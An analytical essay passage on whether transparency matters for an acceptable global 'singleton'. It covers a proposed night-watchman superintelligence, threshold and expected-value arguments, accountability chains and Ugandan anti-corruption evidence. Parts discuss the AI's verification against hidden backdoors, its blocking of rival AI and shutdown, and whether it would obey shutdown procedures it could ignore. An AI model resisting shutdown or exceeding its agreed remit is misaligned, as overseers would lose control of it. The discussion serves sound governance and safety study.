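People might not need to see much of what a ruler does if it does very little. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, the AI alignment researcher Eric Neyman proposes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) with the narrow job of keeping world peace. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's night-watchman state, which protects people from violence and theft, preserves its monopoly on force, and does nothing else. Neyman's machine would do the same for countries. It would stop invasions, genocides and large-scale bioterrorism, and leave individual murders to the national police. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the machine would warn Russia that the invasion would fail. If Russia invaded anyway, the machine would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone.

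It would also prevent anyone from building a comparably powerful AI that might interfere with its work, or from shutting it down except through procedures agreed in advance. That gives it the first of Bostrom's two powers. It wouldn't collect taxes, but it would have considerable control over territory, since it could block conquests on Earth and early claims to space.

Narrow scope seems to reduce the need for openness. People have reason to ask how a government chose its tax rates or school curriculum, but a night-watchman singleton wouldn't choose either. People could also observe some of its results directly, since everyone would notice an invasion. One commenter on Armstrong's essay similarly hoped that a world body that dealt only with existential risks, and wasn't sovereign over its member countries, might allow more diversity and lessen the danger of totalitarianism. The commenter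 cited the medieval Catholic Church as a precedent, since it collected tithes across Europe while the kingdoms there fought one another.

But Neyman wants transparency as well as narrow scope. He wants the major powers to agree on a written description of the machine's duties, and then to have enough access to the building process to verify that its makers trained it on that description and didn't hide a backdoor in it. He isn't sure this is achievable, but thinks it's reasonable to hope for a situation about half as good. Even the full version would give this access only to the major powers, so a citizen of a small country would have to trust other countries' inspectors.

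It might also be hard to keep the singleton's scope narrow. Neyman's list of duties includes preventing entrenched, AI-enforced authoritarianism and stopping "underhanded negotiation tactics" such as extortion. One reader objected that most negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense, because they use leverage over the other side. Another asked what the machine would do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people, or if an ethnic group tried to secede from a state that was massacring it. Somebody has to decide such cases, and the losing side will want to know why it lost. Neyman suggests a panel of humans, perhaps with AI assistance, or telling the machine to simulate a panel and do what its members would agree on. People would find it especially hard to check whether a simulated panel's decision was fair.

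Surveillance raises the same difficulty. An army on a border is easy to see, but a bioweapon might come from a small laboratory, so the machine would have to look in many places. One commenter proposed AI investigators that look for self-replicating weapons and forget everything else. Another replied that a promise to search only for bioweapons is "untrustworthy by default", and that people would be tempted to use the power for other things once it existed. The second commenter thought a sufficiently transparent AI might reduce the problem. That seems right, and it means that keeping the scope narrow depends on openness. A machine strong enough to stop every army could exceed its remit at any time, so people need some way to know that it hasn't.

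Neyman also considers dividing the watchman into several systems, where one chooses an action, another checks that it is within the agreed limits, and another carries it out. This could catch mistakes without making anything public. People would still need some evidence that the checking system was independent of the others.

### Three invented singletons

These standards are easier to compare on particular cases. Suppose there are three possible singletons, and that we know the following facts about them.

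The open democracy is an elected world parliament with all the usual powers of a government. It publishes its debates, its budgets and the reasons for its decisions, with some delay for military matters, and governs about as well as an average developed democracy today.

The secretive administrator prevents wars and pandemics and leaves everything else to local governments. It violates nobody's rights, and people live as well as they do in today's best-run countries. Everyone knows it exists, but nobody can vote it out. It publishes its orders without giving reasons or releasing any records, and it doesn't consult anyone.

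The open but harsh regime is an unelected council that publishes everything, including the reasons for its decisions. Its laws punish petty theft and criticism of the council with forced labour, and it applies them exactly as written.

| Standard | Open democracy | Secretive administrator | Open but harsh regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as the worst developed democracy | Passes | Passes if only people's lives count; probably fails if control over rulers counts too | Fails |
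| As good as the best developed democracy | Fails | Same as above | Fails |
| OK outcome | Passes if it avoids later catastrophe | Passes if it avoids later catastrophe | Passes unless the damage is permanent and drastic |
| Rawls's decency | Passes | Fails, because it gives no reasons and consults nobody | Fails, because of forced labour and punishment for dissent |
| Legitimacy of global institutions | Passes, leaving aside the consent of independent states | Fails, because critics can't get the information they need | Fails, because it persistently violates human rights |
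| Narrow scope, verified by the major powers | Fails, because its powers are broad | Has narrow scope, but nobody can verify it | Fails, because its powers are broad |

The last row isn't a fair test of the open democracy. Neyman proposes the night watchman as a transitional arrangement, and he would let countries form a world government under it as long as nobody forced them to.

Being open does almost nothing to make the harsh regime acceptable. It meets the part of Rawls's standard about defending laws in public but fails the part about human rights. The only standard it might pass is the OK outcome, where openness doesn't count in its favor. So transparency may help make a regime acceptable, but it isn't sufficient.

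The standards differ most on the administrator, and small changes to the example can change the verdict. If the administrator consulted people through their local groups and answered their objections with reasons, it could count as decent even if its archives stayed sealed. Buchanan and Keohane would probably want more, because critics need to check whether the stated reasons are true.

The table also depends on our knowing that the administrator is benign. If only people's lives count, the administrator meets Armstrong's standard, but the people living under it can't know this. They would know that they were safe and prosperous, but they couldn't rule out that it was secretly mistreating people somewhere else or planned to change course later. Transparency can therefore matter even to someone who leaves it out of the definition of "acceptable", because it is one of the main ways to find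 out which side of the line a singleton is on. Somebody deciding whether to help create the administrator would have even less evidence.

### Which singletons are possible?

A commenter on *Singleton* thought Armstrong had started in the wrong place. The commenter thought we first need a sense of which kinds of singleton could arise, and how likely each is, before we can tell where the line of acceptability should go.

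A line between acceptable and unacceptable singletons is most informative when a fair number of the feasible ones fall on each side of it. The three examples above show why this might matter. If most feasible singletons were like the open democracy, Armstrong's lenient bar would accept nearly all of them, and it would be more useful to ask which were best. If nearly all were somewhat worse than any present democracy, the same bar would exclude them and wouldn't help anyone choose between a mildly corrupt world government and a murderous one.

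Armstrong could answer that such a survey needs the detailed predictions he was trying to avoid. There is also a limit to how far the line should move. If every feasible singleton were a brutal tyranny, the least brutal would be the best one available, but it would be strange to call it acceptable for that reason. We can use the survey to judge whether a standard helps us choose between singletons, but not to settle what people are entitled to demand from a ruler.

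Buchanan and Keohane combine the two considerations. They require a fixed minimum of basic human rights and set further demands partly by what is realistic now. They offer their standard only "for the time being" and expect institutions to meet higher ones as people come to understand human rights better. This works for the World Trade Organization because its members can reform or replace it. Under a singleton, people could raise the standard later only if they still had some way to make the ruler meet it.

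## When does transparency change whether a singleton is worth supporting?

Someone deciding whether to push for a singleton has to weigh the existential risk it would remove against the risk of tyranny it would add. Armstrong thinks research on this decision should leave transparency out. He doesn't deny that an open singleton would be better than a secretive one, and in *Singleton* he asks how anyone could trust a government that operates in secrecy. But that comparison doesn't establish whether either kind is good enough to support.

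### Better and good enough

His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A singleton is worth supporting if it reduces existential risk by more than the tyranny risk it adds.
2. Call the transparent singleton A, the secretive one B, and the reduction in existential risk X. Suppose that A is less likely than B to become a tyranny.
3. If both tyranny risks are smaller than X, both singletons are worth supporting. If both are larger, neither is.
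4. So transparency changes the decision only if A's tyranny risk is smaller than X and B's is larger.

Armstrong writes this condition as A > X > B, where ">" means "is better than". So "A > X" means that the transparent singleton's tyranny risk is below the break-even level, X.

Similarly, if you can spend £1,000 a month on rent, learning that one flat is cheaper than another doesn't tell you whether you can afford either. Armstrong concludes that researchers should set aside complete transparency, along with American-style free speech, federalism and private gun ownership, because people would argue about these features endlessly. To show that the argument mattered, they would have to compare two tyranny risks with X instead of one, which he says makes the question twice as hard.

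### Three cases

Armstrong gives no numbers, but his argument is easy to put into a formula. Let an acceptable future be worth 1, extinction 0, and a lasting tyranny 1 − w. The weight w then measures how bad tyranny is relative to extinction. If w is 1, they are equally bad. If it is 0.5, tyranny is half as bad, and if it is more than 1, tyranny is worse. A singleton that reduces the chance of extinction by X and adds a tyranny risk of T changes the expected value of the future by

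X − w × T.

It is worth supporting if this is positive. If t is the tyranny risk of the transparent singleton and s that of the secretive one, transparency changes the decision when

w × t < X < w × s.

Suppose either singleton would reduce existential risk by 10 percentage points and that w is 1. The table shows three invented pairs of tyranny risks, also in percentage points.

| Case | Tyranny risk, transparent | Tyranny risk, secretive | Net gain, transparent | Net gain, secretive | Decision |
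|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 3 | 6 | +7 | +4 | Support either one |
| Medium risk | 6 | 15 | +4 | −5 | Support only the transparent one |
| High risk | 12 | 20 | −2 | −10 | Support neither |

Transparency changes the decision to support a singleton only in the medium-risk case. It halves the danger of tyranny in the low-risk case and reduces it by 8 points in the high-risk case, but in both cases a supporter would make the same choice with or without transparency.

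These verdicts depend on w. If tyranny is twice as bad as extinction, the net gains in the low-risk case become +4 and −2, so transparency becomes decisive. If tyranny is only 0.6 times as bad, the gains in the high-risk case become +2.8 and −2, so transparency is decisive there instead. It is decisive whenever w lies between X/s and X/t. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about whether transparency matters, because one thinks tyranny is worse than the other does. Armstrong chose a low standard of acceptability partly to avoid disagreements about values, but it doesn't avoid this one.

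80,000 Hours thinks a perpetual dystopia could be as bad as extinction or worse, which would make its weight, w, at least 1. Most tyrannies deserve a smaller weight, because a regime that ends and leaves humanity's prospects intact is only what Ord calls "a dark age in our story". So a researcher who counts every century-long dictatorship in T can't also give them all a weight of 1.

### How good are the estimates?

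Caplan's 5% chance of a lasting world totalitarian government is one of the few published figures to compare with the invented ones. It is unconditional, so it includes the possibility that no world government ever forms. Suppose the chance of one forming in the next thousand years is 50%, and lasting world totalitarianism can't arise any other way. Then 5% overall implies a 10% risk if a world government forms, which would exactly cancel an X of 10. But 80,000 Hours thinks 5% is much too high, because most long-lasting totalitarian regimes wouldn't be perpetual. Neither Caplan nor 80,000 Hours gives separate figures for open and secretive governments.

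X is just as uncertain. In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan argues that few problems turned out to be as intolerable as they seemed at the time. He suspects that people overestimate X as well as underestimating T. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that a powerful global government would probably increase existential risk overall, even if some future invention would otherwise devastate civilization.

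One commenter on Armstrong's essay asked why a world government should be good at preventing catastrophes. The commenter argued that it would have the same internal problems as present governments, which often mismanage even predictable disasters, and that wars between states might become conflicts between groups within one state. A reply compared forestry, which many countries manage well on their own, with fishing, which needs international agreement and has suffered badly from overfishing. The comparison gives some support to the case for a world government, but another reply pointed out that a government can divide a forest into plots and hold one company responsible for each. Fish move around, so a single government might struggle to manage them too.

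If the sceptics are right that X is zero or less, transparency can't make a singleton worth supporting. At best, it would eliminate the risk of tyranny, but there would still be no benefit to outweigh the downsides of creating one.

Armstrong says that A > B "tells us nothing" about how either singleton compares with X. That's true if we know only which is better, but knowing how much better helps us judge whether X is likely to fall between them. Suppose X could be anywhere from 0 to 20 points, with every value equally likely, and w is 1. The chance that X falls between the two tyranny risks is then 15% in the low-risk case, 45% in the medium-risk case and 40% in the high-risk case. So if transparency changes tyranny risk a lot, there is a good chance that it will be decisive, and researchers have a reason to study it before they know X.

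It's also hard to estimate the tyranny risk of "a singleton" without assuming something about how open it is, even in a discussion that leaves transparency out. In the medium-risk case, a researcher could reasonably arrive at any figure from 6 to 15, depending on how open a singleton she had in mind, and that figure could determine whether she recommends supporting a singleton or opposing it.

### What the argument assumes

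Armstrong uses the same X for both singletons, but openness could affect how well a singleton prevents catastrophes. If the transparent one had to publish information that helped terrorists, it might reduce existential risk by only 5 points, while the secretive one still reduced it by 10. In the low-risk case the net gains would then be +2 and +4, so the secretive singleton would be the better choice even though it was twice as likely to become a tyranny. Openness could also increase X, for instance if outsiders noticed mistakes that officials had missed. Either way, A's advantage over B, which Armstrong says is easy to show, would no longer be obvious.

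He also assumes that the only choice is whether to support a singleton. Suppose there is a third option, a set of treaties that reduces existential risk by 6 points and adds 1 point of tyranny risk, for a net gain of 5. In the low-risk case, the treaties are better than the secretive singleton (+4) but worse than the transparent one (+7), so a sensible person would support the singleton if it were transparent and choose the treaties if it were secretive. Transparency changes the decision even though both singletons are better than doing nothing. Armstrong's opening paragraph mentions "greater global coordination" as an alternative to a world government, so the third option isn't far-fetched.

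Others may be powerful enough to create a singleton whether or not we support it. Transparency would then matter even in the high-risk case. Neither singleton is worth supporting, but the risk of tyranny would be 8 points lower under the transparent one than under the secretive one. Someone who had opposed world government and lost would therefore still have an excellent reason to campaign for open archives.

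Finally, the argument assumes that supporters can't make their support conditional on transparency. If they could, transparency would matter to them before they decided whether to back a singleton. In the medium-risk case, if a proposed singleton has an even chance of turning out transparent, supporting it regardless has an expected gain of (4 − 5)/2, or −0.5 points, so people should oppose it. But if they can wait to see which kind it is and block the secretive kind, they gain 4 points half the time and lose nothing otherwise, which averages +2. People who can't impose conditions should support the proposal only if they think the chance of transparency is above 5/9, or about 56%.

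There is some evidence that public support for a world government is conditional in this way. Ghassim and Pauli (2024), in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2017 and 2021, asking randomly assigned groups about different kinds of world government. When the proposal gave no details, a majority rejected it, at least when every country counted equally. Support rose significantly when the government was described as democratic (representing people through elections or other forms of participation) or as focused on global issues such as climate change. These versions won clear majorities internationally, with the exception of the United States, where no version won a majority.

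Random assignment makes it likely that the description itself changed people's answers. But Ghassim and Pauli asked about democracy, and a respondent who wants elections might not care much about access to records. Enforcing a condition on a government that is taking control of the world would also be harder than stating one in a survey.

### The exchange in the comments

One commenter on *Singleton* thought that Armstrong's two conditions were "overstated". The commenter argued that if people are going to push for a singleton, transparency is relevant whenever it makes the singleton significantly better, as is any other feature that does so. Transparency would be especially relevant if its initial level was likely to persist or to affect how it developed later, because even a small difference would then add up over a very long time.

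Armstrong reportedly wanted to make the problem binary, and so easier to analyze, by defining what counts as acceptable. On that view, the question of transparency doesn't arise. Someone replied by doubting that it was very useful to think in terms of acceptable and unacceptable at all.

This answer conflates two simplifications. One is pass-or-fail evaluation, or judging outcomes only by which side of a threshold they fall on. The other is treating the choice as a yes or no to a singleton. Transparency can still matter under pass-or-fail evaluation. If 97% of the pupils at one school pass their exams and 94% pass at another, parents who care only about passing still have a reason to prefer the first. Similarly, someone who cares only about avoiding tyranny should prefer a 3% risk to a 6% one. Transparency makes no difference in the low-risk case only because the yes-or-no choice gives people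 no way to act on that preference.

So the original commenter is right even if we accept Armstrong's standard. Armstrong could fairly reply that he was planning research on whether to have a singleton at all, and that people could discuss the best kind later. He suggests this order for libertarian and socialist paradises, where he wants researchers to understand the odds of tyranny before considering anything more ambitious. The order makes sense if the singleton's design is still open when they ask which kind is best.

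### When a threshold loses information

Pass-or-fail evaluation treats all acceptable futures as equally good, which can hide differences between them. Suppose that in the low-risk case the chance of extinction is 20% without a singleton and 10% with one, and that there is no risk of tyranny without a singleton. The chance of an acceptable future is 80% with no singleton, 84% with a secretive one and 87% with a transparent one. By this measure, both singletons are worth supporting.

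Now suppose we can grade futures from 0 to 100, where a developed democracy of today scores 50, and both extinction and tyranny score 0. If the world survives without a singleton, its future scores 80. An acceptable future under the transparent singleton also scores 80, but under the secretive one it scores only 60, perhaps because officials hide their failures and nobody learns from them. The expected scores are:

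- No singleton: 0.80 × 80 = 64
- Secretive singleton: 0.84 × 60 = 50.4
- Transparent singleton: 0.87 × 80 = 69.6

The secretive singleton is now much worse than no singleton, even though it is more likely to produce an acceptable future. Transparency determines whether a singleton is worth supporting here, though it made no difference in the pass-or-fail calculation. The transparent and secretive singletons are 19.2 points apart. Lower tyranny risk accounts for only 1.8 points, and the rest comes from differences between acceptable futures.

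If the secretive singleton's acceptable futures scored 79 instead of 60, its expected score would be about 66. Both singletons would again be worth supporting, and using the threshold would have led to the right answer with much less work. So a threshold works well if futures on the same side of it are nearly equal in value.

*Beyond Existential Risk* calls a strong version of this condition Dichotomy. It requires that almost all likely futures fall into two clusters, one very good and one close to worthless, and that nothing we do can move the future into the space between them. One argument for Dichotomy is that the value of a future may have a ceiling, low enough that most prosperous futures come close to it. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that badness probably has no such floor, since a world full of suffering seems to get worse as it grows. Bad futures would then vary enormously in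 how bad they are. This matters for singletons because a tyranny whose subjects are bored and one whose subjects are tortured both fail Armstrong's test, and openness might affect which one people get.

Another argument is that all other uses of resources may be worth almost nothing compared with the best ones. Forethought is agnostic about this. If it's true, futures would fall into two clusters, as a threshold requires, but the gap between them would be far above the level of today's democracies. A singleton as good as Denmark would pass Armstrong's test and still be in the lower cluster. Outcomes have to cluster on either side of the threshold.

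Forethought also argues that different groups may divide up the resources of the future, and that the future's value could then depend on how much each group gets. A commenter on its forum post replied that with a vast number of groups, their differences would average out, and the total value would be hard to change except by preventing extinction before the division. That might be right for a world without a central authority, but a singleton could set rules for every group at once, so its mistakes wouldn't average out.

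### How different could acceptable futures be?

The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote *Beyond Existential Risk* with Guive Assadi, thinks that the differences between futures in which humanity survives could matter much more than survival itself. MacAskill (2025) distinguishes surviving from flourishing in *Better Futures*. Surviving is the probability that the world avoids a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if the world avoids that loss, as a percentage of the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve.

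He illustrates this with numbers he says are close to his own view: an 80% chance of survival, and a future worth 10% of the best feasible one if we survive. Making survival certain would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. If survival were already 95% likely and surviving futures were worth only 5% of the best feasible one, the second gain would be 361 times the first.

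The same arithmetic makes small improvements to a singleton look very valuable. Suppose the reason for having a singleton is that it raises the chance of survival from 80% to 90%. If Flourishing is 10%, this adds 1% of the best feasible value. Once the singleton exists, transparency would add just as much if it raised Flourishing from 10% to about 11.1%.

But the 36-to-1 ratio compares two complete solutions, and nobody knows how to make every surviving future perfect. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view and claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable in importance. His percentages are also less intuitive than they look, because he defines them using gambles. If a future is worth 10% of the best one, we should be willing to see it replaced by an 11% chance of the best one and an 89% chance of extinction. (He adds that hoping for such a gamble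 doesn't entitle anyone to impose it on people.) Many people would refuse that trade if the guaranteed future was a peaceful, prosperous democracy. For them, Flourishing is higher than 10%, so there is less to gain from improving the futures in which we survive.

Examples make the case for large differences easier to accept. In an essay in the same series, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine a "common-sense utopia" where a hundred billion people live happily, do almost anything they want, and have ended war and environmental destruction. It could still contain serious moral errors. Its people might own conscious digital minds and treat them as ordinary software, or they might stay in one solar system when they could have filled a galaxy with good lives. Today's democracies fall short in more familiar ways. They allow tens of billions of farm animals to suffer each year, for example, so a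 singleton that did the same could meet Armstrong's standard.

Many moral catastrophes happen in full view, so this doesn't yet show that transparency is important. Slave societies didn't hide slavery. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that such arrangements came from prevailing moral beliefs, and that their wrongness often wasn't obvious even to the victims. A singleton could publish everything about its treatment of digital minds and still face no criticism if everyone shared its mistake. Transparency would help more with failures that people would object to if they knew about them, such as corruption or secret prisons. How much it adds to Flourishing therefore depends on how many of a singleton's failures would be of that kind.

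### In defence of simple thresholds

Some readers of Forethought's post *Against Maxipok* defended Bostrom's "OK outcome" rule, and much of their defense also applies to Armstrong's threshold. One argued that the rule is a heuristic, so it makes no sense to call it false, and we should judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with the other heuristics people might realistically use. An elaborate graded comparison of two singletons isn't obviously better if its inputs are mostly guesses. In the example above, the verdict on the secretive singleton depended on scoring its future at 60 instead of 79, and it's hard to imagine what evidence could distinguish the two.

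The same reader thought a weaker form of Dichotomy might be enough. Perhaps most things that could permanently move us away from the best futures would leave us with less than 10% of their value. These would count as existential catastrophes anyway, so a rule against catastrophes would cover most of what matters. This idea supports Armstrong's threshold less, because he uses today's democracies as the standard, and a singleton could match them while closing off most of a much better future.

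Another reader pointed out that a simple rule is easier to coordinate around. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but agreeing on which values to make permanent, or even on a procedure for choosing them, would be much harder. Similarly, people can promise not to create a tyranny without first agreeing on how highly to score an excellent government. This is similar to Armstrong's reason for a low standard, and it seems to be the best argument for one.

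These are good reasons to use a threshold when deciding whether to support a singleton, but much weaker reasons to ignore transparency when deciding which kind to support. People don't need a complete scale of value to see that a 3% chance of tyranny is better than a 6% chance, other things being equal. They could agree on a minimum standard and then choose the more transparent of two designs that met it, unless someone gave them a good reason for secrecy.

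### Would anyone prefer extinction?

Armstrong asks people who would oppose any singleton without their favoured feature whether they would prefer extinction to life in a present-day democracy that lacks that feature. If they would not, he says, "we're back to discussing probabilities and relative tradeoffs".

Armstrong's comparison with developed democracies works well against someone who demands complete transparency, since no country has it and hardly anyone thinks extinction would be better than life in Norway. It also works against someone who insists on private gun ownership, since Japan is an acceptable place to live with very little of it. It works less well for more basic kinds of openness. If a critic says that people must at least be able to find out who governs them and what laws they live under, Armstrong can't point to a developed democracy that lacks this openness.

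The question also compares a secretive singleton with certain extinction, whereas supporters are choosing whether to reduce the risk of extinction by some number of percentage points. Most people would rather lose a leg than die, but they wouldn't have a healthy leg amputated to reduce their risk of death by 1%. Someone can likewise prefer a secretive singleton to certain extinction and still refuse to support one in order to reduce the risk slightly.

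A critic could grant that life under a secretive singleton would be 95% as good as life under an open one and still be right to oppose it. In the low-risk case, the secretive singleton has a net gain of 4 points. With the extinction risks used earlier, it has an 84% chance of avoiding both extinction and tyranny. If living under a secretive ruler makes an otherwise acceptable world 5% less valuable, the expected loss is 5% of 84, or 4.2 points, which is slightly more than the gain.

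MacAskill's way of measuring value suggests a more useful version of Armstrong's question: if you were certain to live in a world with a benign but secretive singleton, what is the largest risk of extinction you would accept to make it transparent? Someone who would accept no risk treats transparency as worthless in itself, while someone who would accept any risk short of certainty is the absolutist Armstrong had in mind. Most people would probably give a small number, but in the low-risk case any answer above about 4.8% would change support into opposition.

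## Would transparency keep a singleton from becoming a tyranny?

The case for preferring an open singleton rests on the assumption that openness makes tyranny less likely. Seeing a ruler do something wrong doesn't stop the ruler from doing it, so anyone who relies on openness has to explain how scrutiny changes the ruler's behaviour.

In *Privacy and Power*, the security expert Bruce Schneier describes a small case where scrutiny had an effect. In 2005, New York police arrested seventeen-year-old Erik Crespo over a shooting. Crespo said a detective had tried to talk him out of getting a lawyer. The detective denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo, but Crespo had secretly recorded the conversation on an MP3 player. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years in prison instead of fifteen, and the detective faced perjury charges.

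### From disclosure to a penalty

The recording led to a penalty through five steps, which together make up an accountability chain:

1. Disclosure: people learn that an official or ruler has done something.
2. Verification: they can check that the report is true.
3. Understanding: they can tell what the act means and why it matters.
4. Mutual knowledge: they know that other people know about it too.
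5. An answer: somebody who can impose a cost does so.

This process can fail at any of these steps. Without disclosure, a court would have had to choose between a detective's word and a suspect's, and Schneier has little doubt that it would have believed the detective. If nobody could have verified the recording, the detective could have called it a fake. A ruler could dismiss any true report the same way if forgeries were easy to make and no independent expert could identify them.

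Some abuses are also hard to understand. Anyone can follow a recording of a detective misleading a teenager about his rights, but few people would notice that a new rule for appointing judges will let a president ignore the courts in ten years.

Without mutual knowledge, people who would have acted together may each stay quiet, like the million in the earlier example who all knew about a massacre. A private letter to every household could disclose an abuse as fully as a television broadcast, but the broadcast would better show people that their neighbours knew too.

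Finally, an abuse can go unchallenged even when everyone knows about it. One reader of *The Transparent Society* pointed out that police can openly ignore the law, and that a video of two officers agreeing that they have done nothing wrong wouldn't change much. In other cases people could respond but don't bother. Peter McCluskey's *Comments on David Brin's book The Transparent Society* gives the example of politicians who reward campaign donors with quotas on imported sugar. This practice survives publicity because each person it hurts loses too little to change their vote.

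As a rough illustration, suppose each of the five links has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones have held. The chance that an abuse leads to a penalty is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Making disclosure certain raises this only to 41%. If nobody can impose a penalty, the chance is zero, however open the ruler is.

Call this combined chance p. If a ruler gains G from an abuse and loses C when somebody penalizes it, a calculating ruler will hold back when

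p × C > G.

With p at 33%, the penalty has to cost the ruler about three times what the abuse is worth. Openness can raise p, but it doesn't by itself raise C. (Some rulers would behave well out of conscience, and openness might help them find their mistakes, but they are not the ones most likely to become tyrants.)

### The objection from supremacy

A singleton seems to make C very small, which suggests that openness can't restrain it:

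1. Openness restrains a ruler only if somebody can respond by imposing a serious cost.
2. A singleton can defeat any threat to its supremacy.
3. Anyone who could impose a serious cost on a singleton would be a threat to its supremacy.
4. So nobody can impose a serious cost on a singleton, and openness can't restrain it.

A reader of *The Transparent Society* made the same point about ordinary police, asking how much it helps to watch them "when they still have all the guns".

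The third step is doubtful. Something threatens the singleton's supremacy only if it could displace the singleton, and many things could do serious harm without displacing it. A general strike can wreck a government's budget without any chance of overthrowing it, so a singleton that could defeat every rebellion might still avoid policies that provoke strikes. The prospect of strikes would restrain the singleton only while it needed people's work.

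A more important reply is that supremacy may belong to the political order rather than to the officials who run it. Bostrom's definition allows for elections for this reason. Suppose the president of a world republic steals public money. Auditors publish the evidence, a court removes her from office, and the police escort her out. The world republic is as strong as it was the day before, because the court that removed her is part of the singleton.

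This reply defeats the objection as stated, since it shows that a singleton can be supreme even if its rulers are restrained. But it doesn't show that the restraints would work. Somebody has to enforce the court's ruling against the president's will, and she might command the forces that defend the republic and use them to resist.

Fisher (2025) argues in *Liberty by Design* that existing states rely for much of this restraint on their own staff, who may refuse an unethical task or tell the public about it. Fisher thinks most soldiers would never fire on civilians, even if ordered to, which makes it harder for a commander to stage a coup. An automated government with an automated army would lose these restraints. Fisher may be too optimistic about soldiers, since troops have often fired on crowds. But even doubt about whether troops will obey gives a commander a reason for caution, which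 obedient machines would remove.

So the reply depends on whom the armed forces obey. If they obey whoever holds office, the president's supremacy is the same as the republic's, and the objection succeeds. But if they obey only orders that independent courts would find lawful, the president can still be removed.

The reply also suits some singletons better than others. A world republic has officials whom voters can replace. If the singleton is a single machine, the ruler and the order are the same, unless its makers have provided a way to replace it, such as the shutdown procedures for Neyman's night watchman. Even then, the machine would have to comply with those procedures despite being strong enough to ignore them.

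Openness could still help before a ruler has full control. A president who wants to escape the courts usually needs time to replace judges and commanders with loyalists. Until she finishes, others can stop her, and they are more likely to try if they can see what she is doing.

### Equal information and unequal power

In his 2008 essay, Schneier attacked Brin's proposal for mutual transparency, arguing that equal disclosure doesn't help people whose power is unequal. A police officer who demands your identity card can search databases for your name, open a record on you or add you to a watch list. Seeing the officer's card gives you no comparable power. Similarly, it makes no sense for a patient who is told to undress to ask the doctor to undress first.

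Schneier suggests treating a person's existing power as an exponent that determines how much more power new information brings. In the table, which uses invented numbers, a citizen and an officer each start with 10 units of information about the other. The citizen's exponent is 1 and the officer's is 2, and anyone who learns more ends up with 20 units.

| Who learns more | Citizen's power | Officer's power | Difference |
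|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| Both | 20 | 400 | 380 |
| Only the citizen | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Only the officer | 10 | 400 | 390 |

Mutual disclosure greatly widens the gap in power between the citizen and the officer. The gap narrows only if the citizen learns more and the officer doesn't, which is roughly what Schneier recommends. He thinks it is generally good to force openness on governments and generally bad to force it on ordinary people. He would record all police interrogations and put cameras in offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists.

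Brin replies in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* that powerful people have never let anyone blind them, and that they would control any rule about who counts as powerful. On his view, the officer will learn more whatever the citizen does. If so, the realistic alternative to mutual disclosure is the last row of the table. Compared with that row, mutual disclosure reduces the difference in power slightly, from 390 to 380, and cuts the officer's advantage from 40 times the citizen's power to 20 times.

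Schneier and Brin therefore disagree less about the value of watching the government than about whether people can keep any privacy from it. Brin's assumption that they can't is more plausible for a singleton than for most governments, because a singleton needs surveillance to do its main job of detecting weapons programmes and similar dangers. But its own laws could forbid it to collect more than this job requires. Mutual disclosure would still leave the officer in the example 20 times as powerful as the citizen.

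Brin argues that citizens can counter the remaining inequality by combining their power and setting powerful groups against each other. Campaigning organizations let people pool their influence, regulators restrain business tycoons, and unions restrain employers. He also says that when police arrest people for recording them, judges throw the cases out "every time". That is surely too strong, but judges can check the police in this way because they don't take orders from them. The same check would work under a singleton only if it contained some independent centres of power.

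A reader of Schneier's essay defended Brin with a more practical suggestion, that the system could log every search an officer makes so that the citizen, or anyone else, could look for a pattern of abuse. Another reader replied that the officers might keep their secret watch list on a piece of paper tacked to a tree in a forest. The first reader accepted this but thought paper lists would stay small because they are hard to share and update. The objection is more serious if a ruler can run a second, unlogged database, because people would then need some way to discover it.

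In 2016, Brin pointed to Estonia as a country that had built part of such a system. Estonians could find out who had opened their official records, and officials had to answer questions about why. He contrasted this with Singapore, which was installing sensors across the city and whose law let officials use the data for policing without court approval. Brin admitted that Estonia's arrangement didn't guarantee freedom, but said it made further efforts to control officials plausible and got citizens into the habit of supervising them.

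### Newspapers and school money in Uganda

The best-known evidence that publicity can restrain officials comes from Ugandan schools. In the mid-1990s the central government paid districts a grant for each primary school pupil, to cover costs other than wages, and local officials kept most of it. The government then began publishing the monthly transfers to each district in national newspapers and their local-language editions, so head teachers could compare these figures with what their schools had received.

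Reinikka and Svensson (2005), in *Fighting Corruption to Improve Schooling*, used a survey of 250 randomly chosen schools and a 2002 follow-up of the same schools. The average school received 24% of its grant in 1995 and 82% in 2001. The median school's share rose from zero to 82%, though about 30% of schools still received less than two-thirds of what the government owed them.

A rise over time could have many causes, so Reinikka and Svensson compared schools at different distances from a newspaper outlet. Head teachers closer to an outlet knew more about the grant, and their schools gained more after the campaign began. The comparison relies on the assumption that distance affected the grants only by affecting what people knew.

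*Fighting corruption does improve schooling* (Kuecken and Valfort, 2015) reanalysed the data and mostly confirmed this part of the study. It found no relationship between a school's distance from a newspaper and changes in its funding from 1991 to 1995, before the campaign, so it is less likely that schools near newspapers were already improving faster. When the same 375 schools were used throughout the calculation, the estimated effect of a head teacher's knowledge fell by more than a third but remained clearly positive.

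The benefits for pupils were less certain. Reinikka and Svensson had left out ten schools where enrolment fell sharply. When Kuecken and Valfort put them back, the effect on total enrolment was no longer statistically significant. The effect reappeared with a more accurate measure, the number of pupils taking the final primary school exam. Kuecken and Valfort found no reliable evidence that the campaign improved learning.

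Hubbard (2007), in *Putting the Power of Transparency in Context*, accepts that information helped but thinks popular accounts give it too much credit. Several other things changed at the same time:

- The government stopped paying districts a single lump sum and began paying grants with conditions into separate bank accounts.
- It abolished school fees in 1997, which nearly doubled enrolment and drew public attention to school funding.
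- The World Bank required a system for monitoring the money, and the American aid agency USAID required that three-quarters of schools receive at least half of their grant.

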